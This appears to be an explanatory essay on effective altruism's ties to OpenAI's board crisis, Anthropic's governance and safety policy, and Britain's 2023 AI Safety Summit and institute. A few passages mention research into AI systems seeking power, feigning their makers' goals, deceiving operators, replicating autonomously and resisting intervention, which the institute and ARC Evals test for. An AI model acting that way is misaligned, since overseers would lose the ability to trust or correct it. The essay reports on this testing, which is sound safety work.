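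Hoffman (2017) made a different complaint in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, arguing that if OpenAI didn't need the money, what it gained from the grant was an endorsement from people known to worry about AI. By Hoffman's count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The piece dates from spring 2017, so the charge that the movement lends AI companies respectability is nearly as old as its involvement with them.

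### Who removed Sam Altman

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded a competitor. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. VentureBeat reported two months later that all the directors who did not work for OpenAI had connections to effective altruism, and many people concluded that the movement had fired him.

The board had six members. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, were two of them, and the other four voted for the removal.

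| Director | Main job | Tie to effective altruism | After Altman's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Strategy director at a Georgetown University research centre | Former Open Philanthropy employee; Open Philanthropy also funded her centre | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Had served on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism | Left the board |
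| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Business link only: a director of Moskovitz's software company, Asana | Stayed |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | None known | Left the board |

D'Angelo's link to effective altruism is too weak to count as a membership, employment or funding tie. That leaves Toner and McCauley as the two directors with clear ties. Removing Altman took four votes on the six-member board, so they could not have done it without D'Angelo and Sutskever. But if other people had held Toner's and McCauley's seats and backed Altman, he would have kept his job.

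OpenAI said when it dismissed Altman that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, hired by OpenAI's new board to investigate, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had already taken Altman back when it published this finding, so it had reason to welcome the conclusion. Still, the finding fits Toner's account fairly well, since even her complaint about safety was that Altman had misinformed the board.

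Sworn testimony has since suggested that Sutskever was more central to Altman's removal than earlier accounts indicated. He gave a deposition on 1 October 2025 in the lawsuit in which Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accuses the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. The departure of three directors during 2023 made that possible. At the request of the outside directors, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Neither Sutskever nor Murati has a known tie to effective altruism.

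The testimony also contains the best evidence for the opposite view. Sutskever testified that, over the following weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He opposed the merger, and Toner seemed to him the most supportive of it. By his account, Toner also argued that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission, which is an easier argument to make for a director who thinks AI might kill everyone.

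Two people with ties to effective altruism cast necessary votes to fire Altman, but someone outside the movement had assembled the case against him, using evidence from another outsider. The claim that effective altruists fired him is therefore wrong about both who did it and why. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part, and Altman was back within five days.

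### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Anthropic is a harder case because the ties to effective altruism there are older than the company. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that an eighth early employee, Benjamin Mann, is often called a co-founder but has no share in the founders' voting power.

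Three rich men in or around the movement were early funders of Anthropic. Tallinn led the first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* also lists him among the company's first backers. Wilcox (2026) names Moskovitz as another in a hostile column, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*. Bankman-Fried led the second round, of $580 million, which Anthropic announced in April 2022. About $500 million of that came from FTX, or some 70 per cent of the $704 million raised in the two rounds.

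That money got the company started but bought little lasting control. Amodei has said in interviews that FTX's shares carried no votes. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts FTX's stake at about 8 per cent and reports that FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for $884 million, but that was the price of only the larger of two sales. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion, and the first two rounds made up half of one per cent of it. Amazon and Google have invested far more than the movement's donors did.

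The history of Anthropic's founders with effective altruism is well documented, mostly in their own writing. Shultz, drawing on a New York Times investigation, dates Dario Amodei's involvement with GiveWell to 2008. In a 2010 guest post on GiveWell's blog, Amodei considered where to give $10,000 and favoured a tuberculosis charity over one that vaccinated children, because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. He later changed his mind. Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky wrote on their 2017 wedding website that they were both excited about effective altruism. Other co-founders reportedly showed a strong interest in it when they shared a house in San Francisco.

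Both Amodeis deny belonging to the movement. Dario said in 2023 that he was not an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Shultz finds the denials absurd, but they are more defensible than that, since people do leave movements and Dario wrote the GiveWell post before the name "effective altruism" existed. Still, the denials are only about a label, and the company's governance is a better guide to whether the founders still reason about risk as they did when they called themselves excited.

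### The trust and the founders' share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this form doesn't make directors answer to the public, so it gave a special class of shares, Class T, to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original schedule, under which the trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three.

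By October 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, lists who chose each director before the company sold shares to the public. Ordinary shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, and outside investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust controlled the other four seats and had filled three, with the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former Trump White House official Chris Liddell and the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The fourth was vacant. The chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote in which the trust's three directors opposed the other three.

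Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, keeps the trust's right to elect and remove a majority of directors. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to choose directors willing to do so.

The filing also creates a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own together. It carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most shareholder decisions, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the rules. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9 per cent, however many shares they buy. The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of the seven control it. If they can't reach a majority, its votes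 are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

The founders' power thus doesn't depend on their wealth. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists founders' holdings that add up to about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give most of that away, which won't change how many votes they have on the Class F share.

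In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI safety, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In Mowshowitz's view, the trust would have real power only once enough founders have left, and even then it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders can't check exactly how anyone would dissolve or amend it.

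The membership of the trust has changed a good deal since it began. All five of the first trustees had some link to effective altruism:

- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, has long-standing ties to the movement, according to VentureBeat.
- Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy. Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026), a partisan article, makes much of his seat.
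- Zachary Robinson was running Effective Ventures in the United States and now runs the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- Kanika Bahl led Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has recommended to donors.
- Neil "Buddy" Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell.

Shah still chairs the trust, but the others have left. The new trustees are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One seat is empty. The number of trustees with ties to the movement has fallen from five out of five to one out of four, not counting Fontaine, whose think tank has received grants from Open Philanthropy.

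After OpenAI's crisis, Tallinn told the news site Semafor that the world should not rely on voluntary governance schemes inspired by effective altruism. Anthropic's design addresses one weakness the crisis exposed, because investors can't easily force out the trust's directors. It does less to protect against a staff revolt. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they lost because the staff would not work without him. There is no publicly known case of Anthropic's trust overruling the founders, so nobody can tell whether it would do better.

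### One safety policy, from proposal to revision

The clearest example of a policy to come out of this network is the responsible scaling policy. A company that adopts one promises to test new models for dangerous abilities and to hold a model back if the safeguards those abilities require are not in place. The idea took shape at ARC Evals, a small group in Christiano's Alignment Research Center that later became the independent evaluator METR. Karnofsky also worked on the idea. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals published an explanation of the concept a week later.

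Anthropic modelled its version on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The models of 2023 were at level 2. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would be at level 3, and Anthropic would need stronger defences against theft and misuse before releasing it. Anthropic promised to pause training if the models improved faster than the safeguards. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level 3 threshold.

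OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These frameworks are much better evidence of influence than a list of shared houses, because the proposal existed outside the companies first, it was specific enough to recognise when they took it up, and the company with the closest ties to the movement adopted it before the others. ChatGPT's success can explain why companies wanted some sort of safety policy in 2023, but not why they settled on tests for particular dangerous abilities, with safeguards that tighten as models pass each threshold.

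The third version of Anthropic's policy, issued in 2026, dropped the company's most demanding commitment, which was to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included this in a list of complaints that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints and discusses. Calvin also objected to Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" because nothing in it binds the company when it uses a model only internally.

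Amodei answered that both changes were necessary for flexibility, and that Calvin had left out what Anthropic gave up for safety. The company had backed SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had put strict limits on biological questions, delayed its Mythos model and refused to sell to Chinese companies. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top". He argues that a company that shows how to build AI responsibly raises the standard for everyone, and that it can do this far more effectively if it is one of the leading companies. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, also defended the new policy.

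The examples on Amodei's list did cost money, but the promise to stop while competitors carried on would have cost the most, and Anthropic dropped it. Similarly, on Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. People tied to the movement invented the promise, got a leading company to make it, and then helped explain why the company could not keep it.

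### Whether safety-minded people should work there

Because of these ties, conservative critics believe the movement has captured the companies. Williams thinks the movement is too close to the companies to restrain them and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and wants humanists to take the lead instead. The article came out on the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

Several facts in the record favour Williams. Researchers worried about safety helped invent the training method that made chatbots sell. More than a fifth of the donations OpenAI received as a nonprofit came from the movement's largest funder. At OpenAI, Sutskever and Leike led a team that was supposed to get a fifth of the company's computing power for research on controlling superintelligent AI. Both left in May 2024. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and then joined Anthropic.

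Belief in the mission can also lead people to see gaining power as a duty. The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press comment, relays a former employee's account of colleagues who think it is responsible for the company to acquire more power because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. Nearly all of Anthropic's employees are now millionaires on paper. They may still judge the risks honestly, but they have to do so despite a strong financial interest.

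Joe Carlsmith spent years making the case for worry about AI before joining Anthropic. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes his nearly seven years on a team that investigated whether AI would come soon, advance fast, have big effects and turn out badly. His own reports covered how AI systems might seek power and whether they might pretend to share their makers' goals. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI, Claude, and the constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave.

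Carlsmith agrees with critics that the technology Anthropic is building could destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic's good intentions don't exempt it from the pressures of a race. He took the job because he thought he could do more good in it than outside the company, and because he doesn't accept that working for a company means endorsing everything it does. If companies are going to build these systems anyway, it matters who decides what values to train into the systems.

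The argument is reasonable for one person but weaker for a whole movement, because each person who leaves a funder or a research institute for a company leaves fewer people outside who know enough to criticise it and own no shares in it. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the company would build the same systems anyway. Without safety-minded researchers, it might build them more carelessly, or it might struggle to attract talent and win the trust of governments, and nobody has tested this. Outsiders can at least read what Carlsmith went there to work on, since Claude's constitution is a public document of about 23,000 words, but they can't read the agreement that governs the trust.

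## How Britain turned to extinction risk in 2023, from government papers and press investigations

In 2023 Britain became the first country to build a government team to test the most capable models of the leading AI companies. The companies that published safety promises that year judged for themselves whether they had kept them. In March, British ministers gave human extinction one sentence in a long policy paper. By November they had hosted a world summit on the dangers of advanced AI and founded an institute to study, among other things, how people might lose control of it. Journalists credited effective altruists with much of this change. The government published a dated paper at nearly every step, so readers can compare the policy changes with the journalists' findings.

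### The groups already in place

Four British organisations had studied threats to human survival for years before ministers took much interest. Two critical articles describe their donors. The left-wing site Novara Media published Matteo Tiratelli's *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up* in April 2023, and Politico published Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* that September.

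| Organisation | Origin | Known funders |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 | Moskovitz, who gave $13 million |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Tallinn co-founded it at Cambridge in 2012 | Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund; Musk and Moskovitz |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | It grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy |
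| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Former civil servants founded it in 2020 | Mainly Tallinn's fund; also the podcaster Sam Harris |

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, after Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has an income of over £2 million a year, nearly as much as some of London's best-known policy institutes.

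People moved in both directions between these groups and the civil service. A Cabinet Office source told Tiratelli of a "revolving door". Markus Anderljung had advised the Cabinet Office before he became head of policy at GovAI. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had worked at the Cambridge centre. In August 2023 she was arranging to spend one day a week at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summit, and was already advising its policy teams informally.

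Donors including Moskovitz and Tallinn had also given £242,000 to a cross-party group of MPs and peers concerned with future generations. A new organisation called Labour for the Long Term gave the shadow health secretary, Wes Streeting, £30,000 for a policy adviser, although it told Tiratelli that it did not align itself with longtermism or effective altruism. Tiratelli is a critic but not a complete outsider, as he has given away a tenth of his income since 2014.

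His article came out nine days after the government's main AI policy paper, so the network it describes was in place while officials were writing that paper. If having people in and around government were enough to change policy, the change should appear in the paper.

### March and April 2023: a policy for growth

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, dated 29 March 2023, shows little sign of the turn to extinction risk. It set out five principles, such as fairness and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them. Ministers planned no new law at first because they feared burdening businesses. Extinction comes up in a box about risks that no single regulator covers. A central unit would monitor "high impact but low probability" dangers, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence and biological risks from AI. Groups such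 as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience often discuss those two dangers together, so someone familiar with their work may have drafted the sentence, but nobody has shown who did.

The think tank was fairly content with the result. In the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, it welcomed the white paper and was particularly pleased that ministers recognised that foundation models might need rules of their own. (Foundation models are large general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT.)

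In mid-April the technology investor Ian Hogarth brought the extreme risks to a much larger audience with a Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023). He described a dinner in London that February at which an AI researcher told him that human-level AI was "possible from now onwards". Hogarth, who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, grew angry afterwards that a few private companies could make decisions affecting everyone on Earth without democratic oversight. He distinguished the harm AI was already doing to particular groups from a disaster that could affect all life. He thought the people running the companies would sincerely welcome government intervention.

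Hogarth drew on people inside and outside the movement's circle. He quoted Legg, Altman and Russell, and used a chart of the growth in computing power by Jaime Sevilla and his colleagues. Sevilla runs Epoch AI, an Open Philanthropy grantee. None of the press investigations found that Hogarth belonged to the movement or had taken its money. The member who shared his essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, on the movement's forum thought Hogarth had got a lot right, and a LessWrong reader was cheered by it after meeting "an ocean of apathy". They seem to have welcomed the essay as good news from outside the movement, which is weak evidence that they had not arranged it.

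On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Its announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, is mostly about the economy. It cites research suggesting that wide use of these models could triple the growth rate of national productivity, and in it the government promises to spend the money on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement". The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called safety the greatest capability Britain could develop, but mainly because people would not adopt systems they didn't trust. On the movement's forum the next day, Pieters (2023), in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, judged that the main motive was economic growth.

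Ministers had first announced the taskforce in March, before Hogarth's essay. By October Sunak was presenting the taskforce's £100 million as more money for AI safety than any other country had spent. The government had committed the money for other reasons and changed its purpose afterwards, so effective altruists should not be credited with winning that sum for AI safety.

### May and June: the money changes purpose

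The change began in public on 24 May, when Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) places the meeting in the cabinet room, six months after ChatGPT's "blockbuster release". According to the joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), the prime minister and the CEOs discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Two months earlier, existential risk had been only an example in a box.

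Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, called in a one-sentence statement for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority like pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, at the top of the signatories. The three executives who had just met Sunak came next. Sunak responded that he was looking at the risk "very carefully". Ministers had already discussed the subject with the companies, but the statement gave them eminent names to cite.

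Sunak announced the summit in June. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reports that policymakers were then "in a state of panic" over the extinction letter and had barely begun to consider how to respond to chatbots.

On 18 June he made Hogarth chair of the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* still mentions growth but makes "cutting-edge safety research" a key focus for the months before the summit. According to Politico, the taskforce was originally meant to build up Britain's own AI capability, and the emphasis on safety came with Hogarth. The companies promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

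Sunak appointed Hogarth, a well-known investor who had just written one of the month's most-read articles on AI risk. No document or witness shows that an effective altruist chose him, but he agreed with the movement about the danger, so his appointment suited it very well. The movement's British newsletter reported the appointment in July.

### How "frontier" became the government's word

Matt Clifford was another go-between. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start technology businesses, and chaired the government's new research funding agency, ARIA. He had advised on the taskforce since April and became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. In June he spoke in London at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference. He urged people who cared about AI safety to join the government or take a secondment there, because most people in policy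 did not know arguments that most of the audience would know. He also warned that dramatic talk of apocalypse did not usually persuade officials.

A government spokesperson said that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement", which leaves open how close he was to it. His speech shows a senior adviser recruiting from the movement, and suggests that as late as June, after the summit had been announced, the movement's arguments had not spread far through the civil service.

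In July GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a paper with academics and staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft on regulating "frontier" models, the most powerful ones. The paper explored licensing, which would require companies to get official permission for such models. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience then presented it at No. 10 to Sunak's special advisers on AI, with two senior officials from the technology department present. Politico learned of the presentation from the think tank's August update.

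On 7 September the government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) gave "potentially significant frontier risks" as the reason, with cyberattacks and biological weapons as the main examples. A ministerial statement of 19 September, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), added that the new name acknowledged the team's role in assessing systems that might threaten public safety and global security. Under the same statement, the taskforce still had to find uses for AI in the public sector, so it kept part of its April purpose.

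The government's vocabulary changed within weeks of a briefing at No. 10, which is good evidence of influence over the agenda, but it is harder to say whose. In July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had launched an industry body that also used the word "frontier". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes their definition, which covers only models that "exceed" the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the term was a moving target that left existing models out of regulation.

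The UK government changed the definition. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction for participants, defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. The word "match" extends the definition to models already on sale, which answers part of Strait's objection and shows that officials did not simply copy the companies' definition.

### What the press found about partners and advisers

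Politico reported that effective altruist donors funded three of the taskforce's first four partner organisations. Open Philanthropy was the Center for AI Safety's main funder. Christiano's Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals, had received $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, $3.25 million from Tallinn's fund and $1.25 million from FTX's foundation, and it promised to return the FTX money. The third organisation had started with a grant that came indirectly from FTX.

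Politico misnames that last partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, as the "Community Intelligence Project". It also calls Holden Karnofsky "Harold" and claims that effective altruists broadly want superintelligent AI at all costs, which is untrue of MIRI and its supporters. Its count of partners is correct, but the Collective Intelligence Project joined to develop tests of social effects, so its involvement is poor evidence of a fixation on extinction. Politico also missed some ties. According to the same progress report, the taskforce would work with Redwood Research, another Open Philanthropy grantee, and RAND, whose head, Matheny, also has ties to the movement.

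The Frontier AI Taskforce had 11 partners by 30 October, according to its second report (2023). The later ones included the AI company Faculty, in which Hogarth had once invested, and the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. The taskforce had also hired Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI who had led an ethics team at Twitter.

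The seven-member advisory board had fewer ties to the movement than the partners did. Three members worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and another was a family doctor. Christiano had clear employment and funding ties. Bengio had a weak tie through Open Philanthropy, which had given $2.4 million to his research institute in Montreal. Clifford was sympathetic to the movement, but nobody has documented that he belonged to it or took its money.

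*Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an investigation by the nonprofit The Citizens in Byline Times, sets out to expose effective altruists but reports at least as many ties to Google. Google had given Bengio's institute about $10 million since 2016, several times Open Philanthropy's grant. Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company in 2017 and again in 2022. Clifford, a taskforce adviser, therefore had a business link to the head of a company whose models the taskforce would test. This is a more ordinary conflict of interest than a shared philosophy, and arguably a more serious one.

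The taskforce's researchers had closer links to the movement. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped plan its research, called himself "EA-adjacent". Politico reports that he had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy, while Byline Times puts his total from effective altruist bodies at about $2.3 million. Krueger's doctoral student Nitarshan Rajkumar had joined the department in April and was its only specialist in frontier AI when Hogarth arrived. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" much of Britain's investment in AI safety. This is the most direct official statement about any individual's influence in 2023, but Rajkumar's only reported tie to the movement is his supervisor's grant. A civil servant supporting the taskforce also taught an AI safety course for BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that the movement funded.

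In 11 weeks under Hogarth, the research team grew from one person with three years' experience to a group with a combined 50 years. Its recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three Open Philanthropy grantees: Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Few other places employed people who tested advanced models for dangerous abilities, so Hogarth had little choice about where to recruit.

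### The conflict-of-interest complaint

Four critics told Politico that these arrangements were unhealthy, for different reasons. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, thought that extinction distracted from the harms AI already causes. She also objected that the word "frontier" gave companies a permanent place in the discussion, because only they build such models. Jack Stilgoe, who worked on a publicly funded programme for responsible AI, called alignment a false solution to an imaginary problem and feared that "a narrow range of interests" would capture the taskforce.

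Luke Kemp and Andrea Miotti shared the movement's worries about AI but objected to its ties to government and AI companies. Kemp, an affiliate of the Cambridge centre who does not call himself an effective altruist, had argued against placing its staff in government. He said outsiders could not trust researchers to be fair if they were so closely connected to the bodies they wanted to regulate. Miotti, of the AI safety firm Conjecture, said that mixing with AI companies had made effective altruists "very subservient" to them. He called this regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, had invested in Conjecture, so ties to him did not guarantee agreement with the taskforce's approach.

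The government disputed that effective altruism had influenced its AI policy and said it had consulted widely. Michael Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that people inspired by the movement had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections. The Cambridge centre and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both said they worked on near-term as well as long-term risks.

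Whittlestone, the adviser who might seem to be the best example of the movement's access, gave the most surprising reply, because she agreed with much of the complaint. She shared the concern that companies dominated the discussion and wanted more independent experts at the summit. In a 2023 Time profile, she almost worried that attention to extreme risks had "gone too far", and named inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power as neglected subjects. She had also encouraged officials to involve AI ethics experts.

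The complaint is strongest on disclosure. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or tools for making them safe, but the government did not publish a list of them. For everyone else, the taskforce promised to follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. When The Citizens asked what that meant in practice, and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, the department did not answer. The public could not check whether officials had handled every conflict properly.

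### Bletchley and the institute

In October Sunak pressed other governments to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). A week later, he quoted the extinction statement at the Royal Society in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He added that people need not lose sleep over extinction and that some experts thought it would never happen, but he argued for acting anyway because "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks".

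The government had published three risk papers to prepare for the summit. One drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Another, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), went to eight outside reviewers before publication. They included Christiano and Bengio, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about such warnings.

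The summit met on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, a British codebreaking site during the Second World War. Its organisers limited attendance to about 100 participants and the agenda to two dangers of AI, misuse by people and loss of human control. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to international bodies already working on them.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", using a technical term, alignment, that few diplomats would have used a year before. The declaration calls fairness, privacy and bias critically important, and does not use the word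 "extinction".

People in and around the movement were pleased with the declaration, but measured in their praise. On the movement's forum, a commenter under *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* gave the wording perhaps a B+, noted that it did not go as far as mentioning AI takeover or everyone dying, and hoped for stronger treaties. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) of the Cambridge centre called the declaration an important step and stressed the responsibility it places on companies.

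On the second day Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still in charge. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's remit as ranging from bias and misinformation to the "most unlikely but extreme risk" of losing control of AI completely. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon praised the institute.

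The UK government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists four things to test: whether a model helps criminals or terrorists, how it affects society, how well its safeguards work, and whether people might lose control of it. The fourth includes a model's ability to deceive the people running it, to "autonomously replicate", and to adapt when they try to intervene. ARC Evals, a group that the movement's donors had funded, had already developed a very similar kind of test and used it on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to look for what it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". It had been a partner of the taskforce since September.

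### Which explanation fits which step

Measured by presence, agenda and decision, the movement's influence differed from step to step.

| Step in 2023 | Most likely cause | Effective altruism's part |
|---|---|---|
| March: white paper | Economic policy | Presence |
| April: £100 million | Growth and national capability | None shown |
| May: existential risk in Sunak's statement | ChatGPT and the company heads | Presence at most, through Amodei |
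| May: extinction statement | Scientists and company heads | Agenda, by funding its organiser |
| June: summit and Hogarth's appointment | Sunak's own choice | Agenda, through its ideas |
| July to September: focus on "frontier" AI | Think tanks and companies together | Agenda |
| September to October: staff and partners | Shortage of specialists | Extensive presence |
| November: declaration | British diplomacy | Agenda |
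| November: the institute's tests | Advice from specialist partners | Probably decision, on loss of control |

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Cambridge centre who does identify as an effective altruist, gave Politico the simplest alternative explanation. Groups like his had been petitioning the government for years, and he was not sure they had become any better at it: "I just think the world's gotten worse." Donelan also pointed to outside events in her foreword to the institute's founding paper, calling ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The white paper supports his explanation too, because the lobbyists were already in place in March but had achieved little.

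ChatGPT was released worldwide, but most governments did not respond by organising a summit on loss of control. Britain had DeepMind in London and a prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who wanted the country to lead on something after leaving the European Union. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, an article for the Institute for Government, Gill credits him with attempting global leadership but notes criticism of the summit's short guest list and gloomy focus. International bodies such as the OECD were already dealing with bias and misinformation, but no other government had taken the lead on extreme risk, which made it attractive to Sunak.

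Sunak's ambition explains why he wanted a summit, but officials also needed material for its programme and people who could do the work. Effective altruist donors had spent years funding both. The movement probably made the most difference through this funding, which helps explain why the emphasis on safety took hold so quickly once Sunak had chosen it.

The government did not change its position on regulation. Two of the think tanks had explored licences for the most powerful models, and one had taken the idea to No. 10 in person. In October Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", much as ministers had written in March. The institute opened as an adviser with no say over whether a company could release a model, and companies shared their models with it voluntarily.

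## British AI policy since 2024

Sunak lost power in July 2024, eight months after he launched the institute. The two Labour prime ministers since then, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, have kept it and increased its funding, but neither has passed the law on powerful AI that their party promised at the election. The movement's influence has lasted best inside the institute, where research on loss of control has grown. Elsewhere in government, ministers have heard mostly from people who wanted Britain to use more AI. The group now running the most visible campaign for a law accuses the AI safety community of timidity.

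### A new name and a narrower remit

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, describes a new team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although in 2023 the UK government had asked it to study social harms like bias as well as loss of control.

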